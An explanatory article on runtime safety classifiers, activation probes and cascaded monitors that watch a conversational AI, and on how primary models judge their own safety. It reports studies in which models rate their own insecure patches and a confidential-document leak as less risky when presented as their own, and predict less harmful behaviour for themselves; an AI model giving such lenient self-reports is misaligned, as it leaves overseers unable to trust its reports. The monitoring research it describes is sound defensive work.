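# Runtime monitoring of conversational AI using independent safety classifiers

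## Safety classifiers that watch a conversation, and how they score it

A safety classifier is a model that reads a conversation between a person and an AI system and scores how likely the conversation is to break a safety policy, a written account of what the system should not produce or help with. Only the primary model, which is separate from the classifier, replies to the user. Runtime monitoring means running the classifier alongside the primary model while people are using it, instead of relying only on tests before release. Developers train primary models to refuse harmful requests, but that training sometimes fails, and the classifier gives the operator a chance to catch the failure. Industry writing often calls a safety classifier a "guardrail" or "guard model".

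### One exchange, from request to answer

Suppose a user tells an assistant that the neighbor's dog barks all night and asks what to mix into its food to keep it quiet. The product sends the request to both the primary model and the safety classifier. If the classifier scores the request as harmful enough, the operator's software can reject it before the primary model starts to respond.

If this borderline request goes through, the primary model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Most chat products stream the answer, showing each piece of text as soon as it is generated. The answer might suggest talking to the neighbour and warn against drugging other people's animals. It might also name a sedative and explain how to hide it in meat. The classifier checks the text as it is generated, and if instructions for sedating the dog begin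 to appear, the software can stop the stream and replace the rest with a refusal, but the user may have already read what was shown before then.

So the primary model generates, the classifier supplies a number, and a rule that the operator wrote decides what happens next.

### Score, threshold and verdict

The classifier's score is usually a number between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.8, and the verdict is unsafe if the score is above it and safe if the score is below it. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of truly harmful cases that the classifier flags. It also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, so moving the threshold improves one measure but worsens the other.

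Developers balance false alarms against missed harmful requests in different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, set thresholds in most of its experiments so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, instead assigned a penalty to each type of error when screening for requests for help with cyber-attacks. The penalty was 50 points for a false alarm on everyday traffic, 5 for a missed harmful request, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembled an attack. The paper then used the threshold with the lowest total penalty. The much larger penalty for false alarms on everyday traffic makes sense because harmful requests are rare.

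The share of all cases that are harmful, called the base rate, largely determines how likely a flag is to be correct. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and both stay the same wherever it is used. On a test set where 54.7% of the cases are harmful, about 96% of its flags are correct. On one where 7% are harmful, about 58% are correct. On live traffic with one harmful case in a thousand, fewer than 2% are correct.

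The first two of those base rates come from real benchmarks. The 54.7% comes from 79,331 prompts that Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) assembled for *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. The 7% comes from ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts included in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA. Most such benchmarks report an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision changes with the base rate, so F1 does too. The invented classifier would get 0.93 on the first set and 0.70 on the second. An operator therefore can't learn much from an F1 score about how many false alarms to expect in production.

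### What the classifier reads

Some classifiers read only the request, and others read only the answer. Checking the request can stop a harmful exchange early and, as Artificial Analysis points out, save the cost of running the primary model. Checking the answer can catch a harmful reply to an innocent request.

Separate request and answer classifiers each check only one half of the conversation. "Crush one tablet into wet food in the evening" reads like advice from a vet, but if the user asked how to silence a neighbour's dog, it is help with drugging someone else's pet. An exchange classifier judges an answer together with the request that prompted it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate request and answer classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which first scores the request alone, then keeps scoring the growing answer together with the request, in batches of tokens.

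The change required about 50% more computation because a larger model now had to read the answers. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older pair, but the two systems guarded different Claude models, so the lower rate may not be due entirely to the wider view.

Much of the published evidence covers only requests. Harsh and colleagues scored only prompts, as did Artificial Analysis, and Kramár and colleagues monitored only what users sent in. These results don't measure how well classifiers judge answers, and classifiers can rank differently on that task.

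### Three ways to build one

The most common design is a language model that writes its verdict. The operator puts the policy and the conversation into a template, and the model completes it with "safe" or "unsafe", often adding the category of harm. The score can be the probability the model assigns to "unsafe". *CircleGuardBench*, a benchmark for moderation models, describes Llama Guard as using safe and unsafe probabilities, while OpenAI's moderation service returns a separate probability for each category of harm. Some classifiers of this type write out their reasoning before the verdict, which takes longer.

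A classification head lets a model score text without writing an answer. It is a small final layer, attached to a language model or to an encoder (a compact network that processes text), that converts the model's internal representation of the text into scores. Classifiers built this way can be very small. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) that comes within 1.4 F1 points of the best of several classifiers 10 to 40 times its size. A head can also give a score at every token, as one version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard does for streamed text.

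An activation probe goes further and does without a second reader. While the primary model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, its activations. A linear probe takes that list, h, and computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The primary model has to compute h anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues work this out for Google's open Gemma models: a probe reading every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against some 8 billion for one pass through a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

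A classifier that takes little compute can still be accurate. Kramár and colleagues compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they prompted to act as a classifier. Both missed 8.58% of short harmful requests. The probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of everyday short prompts and Flash on 0.3%. But probes were less reliable on inputs that didn't resemble their training data. In multi-turn conversations that gradually became harmful, the probe missed 26% of cases and Flash 14%. In very long inputs, a simple probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of harmful requests, because a few harmful sentences barely change an average over a million tokens. The chosen design looked for the worst short stretch instead and missed 3%.

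Meta's Llama Guard was an early example of the verdict-writing design. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists the first version, from 2023, as a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model further trained on 13,997 labelled examples. It also lists Llama Guard 4, from 2025, and competitors with much larger training sets, including Qwen3Guard (2025) with 1.19 million examples and YuFeng-XGuard (2026) with 2.80 million. *Opir* (2026), which introduces another compact classifier, still describes the current generation as mostly language models that read a policy in their prompt. Large developers now tend to combine designs, running a probe or a small classifier first.

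### What "independent" can mean

Operators want a second judgment of the conversation, which is most useful when it does not repeat the primary model's mistakes. A classifier can be independent of that model in its weights, training data, policy or developer, but independence in one respect does not guarantee independence in the others.

A safety classifier can be independent of the chatbot it watches in some ways but not others. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that the Qwen Team built on its own Qwen3 language models. Other Qwen models voted on the labels for its training examples, and a further Qwen model then corrected them. If an operator uses Qwen3Guard to watch a Qwen chatbot, the two models have separate weights, but they share a developer and an ancestor model, and related models did much of the labelling. Meta's Llama Guard would at least come from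 a different developer. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard, for which the operator supplies the policy as text and can change it without retraining.

A probe on the primary model is only partly independent of it. The probe has its own weights, and its developers choose its labels and policy, but all its input comes from inside the model it monitors. If the primary model's activations do not distinguish the question about the neighbour's dog from a question about one's own, no probe can recover the difference. A probe must also be built for a particular model. In *PGuard* (2026), Alibaba's AAIG group applied one training recipe to several primary models but still had to select layers and train the guard separately for each. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional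 Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might withstand deliberate attacks less well than separate classifiers, partly because they sit inside the model under attack.

That study also tested a partly separate classifier, which used a copy of the primary model's last layer, retrained to classify, and shared all the layers beneath it. It performed about as well as a fully separate classifier a quarter of the primary model's size. In an illustrative estimate, it added about 4% to the computation, compared with 25% for the fully separate classifier, which has to process the same text again.

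### A probe in front, a classifier behind

The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 with both a probe and a separate classifier. Its narrow policy covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A linear probe scores Sonnet's activations on every exchange, all the way through the answer. If the probe's score stays under a first threshold, nothing more happens, and no other model ever reads the conversation. If the score crosses the threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic made by further training of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and that reads request and answer together. About 5.5% of traffic takes this route. The system then merges the two opinions:

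z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a logit, which σ converts to a score between 0 and 1. A logit of zero corresponds to a score of 0.5, and positive values lean towards unsafe. Suppose the probe gives 2.0 and the classifier gives −3.0. The weighted sum is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, a score of about 0.44. If the classifier had given −1.0 instead, the sum would be 0.65 and the score about 0.66. With a final threshold of 0.5 (an invented figure), the first exchange would continue and the second would end in a refusal, because the probe's logit still counts after the probe has flagged an exchange.

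The first threshold can be loose because crossing it only makes the operator run a little more computation and doesn't affect the user. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the system, compares escalation to calling a manager.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored live traffic without acting on it. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Out of 100,000 exchanges, the probe would escalate about 5,500 and the combined score would flag about 50. More than 99% of the probe's escalations did not lead to a flag, which would be unacceptable if each escalation meant a refusal.

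The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system flagged, harmful or not, so the false positive rate can hardly be higher, but it doesn't measure recall. The headline comparison is generous. Anthropic compared the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first version of the system, a fall of 87%. In the paper's table, Anthropic's later implementation of that older design refused 0.073%, which makes the fall about a third. Two intermediate versions refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

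The arrangement uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, and about 8 times less than an intermediate version that had a small language model in front instead of a probe. The eightfold figure can be reconstructed from each stage's computation and its share of the traffic. The small model used about a third as much computation as the classifier behind it and read all the traffic, while the classifier read about a tenth. Together they used roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the computation needed to run the second classifier on everything. With a probe that needs almost no computation and escalates 5.5% of the traffic, that fraction falls to about 0.055. Anthropic estimates that the whole arrangement would add roughly 1% to the computation of serving Claude Opus 4.

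The more accurate second stage cannot add recall, because exchanges that the probe scores as harmless never reach it. *PGuard*, from the Alibaba group, reports the same limit. Adding an outside classifier behind the built-in guard improved only precision. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, so that the probe's score decides the outcome when it is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the requests in between. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of requests gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, at around a fiftieth of Flash's cost, though the error bars were wide.

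A probe that takes little compute can improve on a classifier that has read the whole exchange, perhaps because the two rank exchanges differently. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers ranked some 7,000 exchanges from people whom Anthropic had invited to try to obtain harmful information. They used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two classifiers rank every exchange in the same order from least to most suspicious and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation between the probe and the separate Haiku-based classifier was lower than the correlation between that classifier and a second, smaller one.

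The two separate classifiers ranked cases more alike than the probe and the classifier did, even though the probe is part of the primary model and the classifiers have separate weights. This is the opposite of what the usual idea of independence would suggest. Similar training on the same data seems to have made the separate classifiers' rankings similar. A low correlation alone proves little, since a noisy judge also correlates poorly with a good one. But averaging the probe with the classifier caught more harmful exchanges than averaging the two separate classifiers did, so the probe's differences carried information. These results come from deliberately difficult exchanges on one narrow subject. They also compare the monitors only with each other, so they don't show which errors the monitors share with the primary model.

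### One conversation, several policies

Two classifiers can disagree about a question concerning a neighbour's dog even when both work correctly, because they may apply different policies. One policy forbids any request that could lead to an animal being harmed, while another allows the question and assesses the primary model's response.

The Qwen Team built this disagreement into their classifier, Qwen3Guard, by adding a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. It covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose rules apply. To find such cases, the team split the training data in half and trained a stricter and a looser model on each half by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example as controversial when the two models disagreed. An operator can run the classifier in strict mode, which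 counts controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts it as safe.

Changing only how the middle label is treated, with the same weights, has a large effect on test scores. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 8-billion-parameter version gets an F1 of 68.9 on ToxicChat in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, a test set whose labels follow a stricter policy, it gets 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The gap mostly shrinks to a point or two when the classifier scores answers instead of requests. The team guesses that some test-set creators let borderline requests through and trust the primary model to answer well, while others want to block them before the model answers.

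A classifier's ranking can depend on whether "controversial" verdicts count as unsafe. Harsh and colleagues counted them as unsafe and ranked the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard first of 14 classifiers by recall, at 84%. If controversial verdicts count as safe, its recall falls to 47% and it drops to tenth, while its precision rises from 69% to 89%. The Qwen Team's headline averages use whichever way of counting scored better on each test set, a choice an operator cannot make with unlabelled traffic.

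### Accuracy and speed of current classifiers

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a range of classifiers on the same collection of test sets and timed them. Its own classifier, also called REALGUARD, reasons in internal states, whereas GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning in full. Times are in milliseconds per input, with inputs processed eight at a time.

| Classifier (parameters) | F1, requests | F1, answers | Time (ms) |
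|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 68.8 | 65.1 | 29 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 65.5 | 64.4 | 62 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 77.8 | 77.9 | 74 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (0.6B), loose | 80.7 | 78.0 | 33 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B), strict | 76.5 | 81.3 | 64 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B), loose | 83.7 | 79.1 | 64 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason (8B), verdict only | 80.2 | 79.1 | 34 |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 792 |
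| REALGUARD (8B) | 82.8 | 81.6 | 57 |

Larger models score little better in this table. Llama Guard 4 is larger and slower than its predecessor but scores slightly lower, and the smallest Qwen model beats both by a wide margin. A classifier takes more than ten times as long when it writes out its reasoning as when it gives only a verdict. Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose changes its score on requests by 7 points, which is more than the gap between most of the recent models. The scores therefore partly reflect how closely each classifier's policy matches the labels.

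The newest comparison, in *PGuard* (November 2026), shows even closer scores. On requests, five separate classifiers average between 0.81 and 0.83, and Alibaba's built-in guard, which reads the primary model's activations, reaches 0.84. On answers, YuFeng-XGuard leads with 0.88, and the built-in guard gets 0.86.

Results on harmless traffic vary more, both between classifiers and between test sets. In strict mode, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flags 0.4% of requests from Alpaca, a set of plain instructions, and 13% of requests from WildChat. The Alibaba group counted all of these WildChat requests as harmless, and WildGuard flags 5.5% of them. On the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues, the smaller Qwen3Guard flags 46% of the safe cases, all of which come from a single collection of prompts gathered for research on toxic language. The false positive rates for these two sizes of Qwen3Guard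 differ by a factor of about a hundred, mainly because the test sets differ in what counts as harmless, so an operator would have to measure the rate on their own traffic. None of these rates is comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because that figure is for a policy about weapons of mass destruction, while these classifiers also cover insults, sex and self-harm.

Classifiers that take their policy from the operator are even harder to rank, because each result depends as much on the policy text and the labels as on the model. OpenAI report an F1 of about 80 on ToxicChat for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, using a short policy written for the test. The same model missed 75% of the unsafe prompts in the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues. The larger version scored 46% on OpenAI's internal evaluation, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the human labels under several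 policies at once.

The designs differ most clearly in cost. In *PGuard*, serving a second large model as a guard raised the total cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the primary model alone, while the built-in guard added 2% to 4%. To limit cost, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select which content its slow reasoning classifier reads. In some cases, OpenAI also lets the reasoning classifier lag behind the conversation, so users don't have to wait for it and OpenAI can still intervene afterwards.

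## How a primary model judges its own safety

A safety classifier is worth running if it catches what the primary model would have let through. To check this, an operator needs to know how the primary model judged the same exchange. That judgement is harder to obtain than a classifier's score because an ordinary chat never requires the primary model to state whether the exchange is safe. The operator has to infer a judgement from the model's behaviour, ask the model for one, or read one from its activations, and these methods can give different results for the same exchange.

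### Four kinds of self-assessment

A model's choice to refuse or comply already gives one sign of its judgement in every conversation, but the operator still has to label the answers. Searching for phrases like "I'm sorry" doesn't work well, because some answers apologise and then supply harmful material anyway, as Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. A second model with a written rubric can handle such cases. The rubric in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) has three classes: full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. An answer that refuses and then goes ahead counts as partial refusal, such as one that declines to discuss drugging a neighbour's dog but then names a sedative.

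Whether a model refuses a request does not reliably show whether it judged the request harmful. It may refuse a harmless question because it resembles a harmful one, or comply without having weighed the harm. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, also found that models often recognise a request as harmful when asked about it separately, yet still answer it.

The operator can get a more direct judgement by asking the model, after it answers, to rate how risky the answer was, say from 0 to 10. The rating depends on the wording of the question, where it comes in the conversation, and how strictly the model uses the scale. Reasoning models also comment on safety unprompted in the text they write before answering, but a model can note that a plan is illegal and carry on planning. For this reason, the labelling instructions in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety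 Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) count a sentence as safety-aware only if it recognises the harm and uses that to refuse, stop or redirect.

The operator can also ask the model to predict whether it would refuse a request, then check the prediction by sending the same request in a new conversation. This measures how well the model forecasts its own behaviour, so a model that correctly predicts it will help with a harmful request, such as drugging the dog, still gets a perfect score. The prediction is based only on the request, because the model has not answered it yet.

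Internal signals come from a probe on the primary model's activations. What the probe measures depends on where it reads. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers. At the end of the instruction, requests clustered by whether they were harmful. At the end of the prompt, they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. A probe can therefore pick up harmfulness or the coming refusal, which *HARC* (2026) also treats as separable, and an operator needs access to the model's internals to use either. (The probability that a model assigns to the word "unsafe" when asked for a verdict is easier to get, and works as a finer-grained stated rating.)

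### The same answer, rated in three places

Asking the model to rate its own answer is the easiest of these to add, since it takes only one more question at the end of the chat. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested the drawbacks of this method by comparing ratings of the same content in different positions. In the baseline format, the user started a new conversation with a message containing a piece of code or a proposed action for the model to review. In the previous-turn format, the content appeared in an earlier assistant turn, as the model's own output, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the content and the rating in a single response. The study covered ten models, mostly on coding and computer-use tasks, with some ethical stories and multiple-choice questions.

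The clearest results come from code, because running a project's tests shows whether a proposed change, or patch, works. Khullar and colleagues scored the model's ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline format (the model reviewed the code in a fresh conversation), 0.92 in the previous-turn format, and 0.89 in the same-turn format (the model rated the code in the response that contained it). The model therefore put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in the baseline format and about 11 in 100 in the same-turn format.

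Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, which brought the two groups' ratings closer together. Moving the threshold cannot restore that separation, although it would have fully corrected for an equal rise in every rating.

Models also rated actions as less risky when the actions were presented as their own. In one test with insecure patches, the model was five times as likely to approve patches presented as its own work. In a simulation where an assistant handled company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline format, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times less common. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

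It is not settled why the correctness ratings were worst within a single turn. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an output acts as a commitment, and that training models to behave as coherent agents may distort how they evaluate their own work. That would fit the result, since a rating in the same turn continues the text it is supposed to judge, with no new message in between. However, approvals of insecure patches shifted most in the previous-turn format, so the ordering doesn't hold everywhere.

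Simply telling the model who wrote the content had little effect on its ratings. In the baseline format, average ratings of an insecure patch typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. *Structured but Fragile* (2026), a study of security decisions, similarly found that swapping the model names on competing plans changed evaluators' scores for plans carrying their own name by an average of 0.0 over 108 comparisons.

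The bias is also distinct from self-preference, the better-known tendency of models to favour their own answers over other models'. A model can compare answers fairly and still judge leniently an answer it has just given. The evidence for self-preference has also weakened. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-ran four prominent studies and attributed 89.6% of the measured effect, on average, to the evaluator's uncertainty. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, shows no strong sign that judges are lenient towards their own model family.

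### Why tests on prewritten text flatter a self-monitor

A developer testing a self-monitor will usually collect and label one set of transcripts, then run every candidate model over it. The transcripts may be placed in the assistant's turn to match the deployed format, but the candidate still didn't write them. In the coding test, the bias disappeared when one model rated patches written by another, and AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both self-attributed formats. The developer would therefore conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a fresh conversation, and would discover the mistake only when the model judged its own output.

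A threshold set using prewritten answers would also be too high. Suppose prewritten harmful answers get risk ratings of about 8, and the developer sets the alarm at 6. If the model rates its own harmful answers at about 5, most of them won't trigger the alarm. Testing on prewritten answers would not reveal this, because the model gives the lower ratings only when it judges what it has just written.

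A model's bias toward its own work can show up even when the text is prewritten. Khullar and colleagues saw meaningful shifts on a fixed set of 200 computer-use scenarios. On prewritten essays, the results ranged from 0.74 points in the model's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3, so a developer who relied on them could wrongly conclude that Gemma 3 rates its own work harshly.

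The evidence is more limited for ordinary chat than for code. The question-answering results were weaker and less consistent, though most of those tests used prewritten text, where the bias is hardest to detect. In the test closest to a chat, models wrote short stories about moral dilemmas and then rated how harmful the stories were. There too, the shift in ratings tended to be largest when a model rated its own story.

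### Can a model predict its own refusals?

Asking a model for a prediction before it answers avoids this problem, since it has not yet committed to a response. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests, each with two paraphrases, across ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm. Each model first stated whether it would refuse a request, how confident it was and how harmful the request seemed. It then received the same request in a fresh conversation, and an automated labeller classified the response as full or partial refusal, or full or partial compliance.

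Plain accuracy mixes up two things: how well a model can tell its future refusals from its future answers, and how readily it predicts a refusal when unsure. Gondil separated them with signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception. The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. Then

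d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the predictions carry no information, and higher values mean that the model separates the two kinds of request better. The criterion c gives the leaning, with negative values for a model that predicts refusal too readily. A model that foresees 98% of its refusals and raises false alarms on 9% of the requests it answers has d′ = 2.05 + 1.34 = 3.39 and c = −0.36.

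| Model | d′ | c | Accuracy, all requests | Accuracy, requests it almost always answers | Accuracy, requests it almost always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 68.7% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% | 96.4% | 95.8% |

Llama has the second-highest d′ and the lowest accuracy. It predicted nearly all its refusals, but it also predicted that it would refuse many requests it then answered. Its figures are slightly inconsistent. By the formulas, a d′ of 3.29 and a c of −0.86 imply false alarms on about 22% of the requests it answered, while the accuracy of 68.7% implies about 31%. Its real sensitivity may therefore be lower than reported, but both rates indicate a strong bias towards predicting refusal.

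All four models did much worse on requests that they sometimes refused and sometimes answered depending on the phrasing, with accuracy between 56% and 79%. Operators would most like a second opinion on these requests. A model's confidence helps only if it is well calibrated. Sonnet 4.5 gave the top confidence score for 85% of requests and was right on 98.3% of those. Llama was right 76.3% of the time at top confidence, and GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors with full confidence.

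The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals. Counting only full refusals changes accuracy by 15 to 32 points for the Claude and GPT models, which often decline one part of a request and help with another. This change is larger than most of the differences between models in the table, and it puts Llama (79.7%) ahead of GPT-5.2 (56.8%).

A model could do well in the study using only general information about which requests AI assistants tend to refuse, so the study doesn't establish that the model draws on any information about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) controlled for this by having 12 models predict how often they would show behaviours such as giving in to pushback or lying under pressure, then answer the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". When the models were given the exact test items,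 their predictions about themselves correlated with measured behaviour at 0.24 and their predictions about AI agents in general at 0.28, a difference within the margin of error. When given only a description of the situation, however, the models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

None of those behaviours was refusal, and models may predict their own refusals more accurately. Still, Gondil has no such control, which matters for monitoring. If a model's refusal predictions rely mostly on general knowledge about AI assistants, a safety classifier that reads the same request may already have most of the information they provide.

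### When verdict and action match

The two studies of self-report do not show whether a model acts on its verdict. Chu and colleagues studied a situation where models often give no verdict. They paired 1,357 harmful passages, pasted in by the user, with nine harmless tasks, such as translating or summarising, and ran every combination on nine models. On average, translation produced a harmful response for 51% of the passages. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest closed models in the set, produced harmful responses on more than three of the nine tasks for the average passage.

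In a follow-up with 94 hateful passages and six older models, Chu and colleagues varied only the instruction that came with the translation task. When the instruction told the models to check the passage for violations before starting, five of the six produced harmful translations less than 5% of the time. The sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fell from 100% without that request to 27.7% with it. Every model acted on its stated verdict in more than 93.5% of cases, refusing passages it had called harmful and translating those it had called harmless.

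So when these models comply without being asked to check the content, their compliance is poor evidence that they consider it safe. An operator who logs compliance as "safe" will overstate how much content the primary model considers safe, and any later comparison with the classifier will include the same error.

The match rate is easy to overrate because the verdict and action came in the same response, and a model that has just written that a passage is hateful will tend to continue with a refusal. A match also doesn't mean that the verdict was right. If GPT-3.5 Turbo translated 27.7% of the passages and departed from its own verdict in at most 6.5% of cases, it must have wrongly judged at least a fifth of these harmful passages acceptable. The test covers only one task and one type of harm.

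Asking the models to check their own safety changed how they behaved, so the check is a safety measure as well as a measurement. An operator who wants to know how the primary model normally behaves can't ask for the check before the model answers.

### Self-audits across twelve models

Self-ratings could also help an operator choose between primary models, if the models that report fewer problems actually had fewer. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested this for over-inference, or making claims about a user that the user's own statements don't support. Over-inference is more a fault of honesty than a breach of a typical safety policy, but the same method can be used to test safety self-ratings. Each of 12 models received three facts about an invented person and wrote things like a dating profile or a description of the person's home. In a separate turn, the model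 listed the claims it had made and labelled each as grounded, reasonable, stereotyped or fabricated, with the last two counting as over-inference. An outside judge, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled the claims in the same responses. On a sample of 400 claims, the judge and a human annotator agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

Models with lower self-reported rates of over-inference tended to have higher judged rates. Qwen3-8B had the lowest self-reported rate, 13.0%, and the highest judged rate, 48.7%. Kimi K2.5's self-reported rate was 58.2%, and its judged rate was 43.1%. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two rates was ρ = −0.60, with a 95% interval from −0.90 to +0.06.

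That interval includes zero, and the 12 models come from only 7 families, so they are not independent cases. Sun and colleagues call the result exploratory. It also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the two models that judged themselves most leniently. Without them, the correlation in the published figures weakens to about −0.33. The safer conclusion is that self-reported rates don't show which model is better, since the data don't require the stronger claim that these rates tend to rank models in reverse.

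The self-reported rates probably differ mostly because some models are stricter than others about calling their own claims unfounded. The self-reported rates span 45 points, while the judge's rates span only 14, from 35% to 49%. Within a single model, where strictness stays roughly constant, the self-audit was somewhat useful for identifying responses with above-average over-inference. Its AUROC was 0.58 for Qwen3-8B and as high as 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus, where 0.5 is chance.

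Part of the gap comes from differences in the instructions given to GPT-5.5 and the judge. Only the judge was warned that a claim can be fabricated even if the task seems to require it, as when a dating profile mentions what the user wants in a partner. GPT-5.5 also split the text into more claims, listing about 34 per response when auditing itself, while the judge found about 12 in the same text.

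### How to ask

Each of these studies suggests something that a protocol for collecting self-ratings has to fix in advance. Most importantly, the primary model should rate its answer in a fresh context. Once the answer is complete, the operator should open a new conversation with the model and paste the request and the answer into the user's message. In the coding test, this restored the AUROC to 0.99 even though the model was reviewing its own patches.

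The prompt should also say "this answer" rather than "your answer", so that it doesn't state who wrote it. Stating authorship changed ratings only slightly, but leaving it out has no downside. The position of the text is a stronger cue, so removing the label would not be enough if the answer stayed in the original chat.

The primary model should get the same policy text as the safety classifier, so that they don't disagree just because they were given different rules. The response format should also be fixed, with the same wording for every model and every month. It should consist of one verdict per exchange, safe or unsafe, followed by a score on a stated scale. If the model decides how many claims to list, as in the self-audits, its rate of problems depends partly on how finely it divides the text.

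A developer should then test the whole procedure on answers the primary model generated itself, and set the threshold separately for each model. Each rating takes extra computation. A follow-up question in the same chat can reuse computation the model has already done, but a fresh conversation requires the model to process everything again, so an operator with heavy traffic may be able to rate only a sample of answers.

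A fresh-context rating also records only how the primary model judges the exchange as a reader, which may differ from whatever guided it while it was writing. Evidence of what guided it has to come from the live conversation, so the operator should log the refusal label, and any available internal signals, alongside the rating.

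## Comparing the two verdicts turn by turn

An operator with a record of both verdicts can sort each turn (one user request and its answer) into one of four cells.

| | Primary model: safe | Primary model: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: safe | Usually harmless, but includes any harm that both missed | The primary model was too cautious, or the classifier missed something |
| Classifier: unsafe | A false alarm, or harm that the primary model missed | Usually harmful, but includes harmless turns that look dangerous to both |

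Turns that only the classifier flags include harm that the primary model would have let through, which is the reason for running the classifier. They also include false alarms, which can easily outnumber the real catches when harmful requests are rare. When only the primary model judges a turn unsafe, either it was too cautious or the classifier missed something. The table doesn't show which verdict was right in either case. It also doesn't separate harmful turns that both accept from harmless ones.

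### Refusing a request and judging an answer

Counting every refusal by the primary model as "unsafe" and every other answer as "safe" is the quickest way to fill in its side of the table, but it confuses whether the request was harmful with whether the answer was. Suppose a user asks how to sedate the neighbour's dog and the primary model replies, "I can't help with that." The model has probably classified the request as harmful, but its answer is safe. The table will show agreement if the classifier reads the request, and disagreement if it reads only the answer, even though both verdicts are correct in each case.

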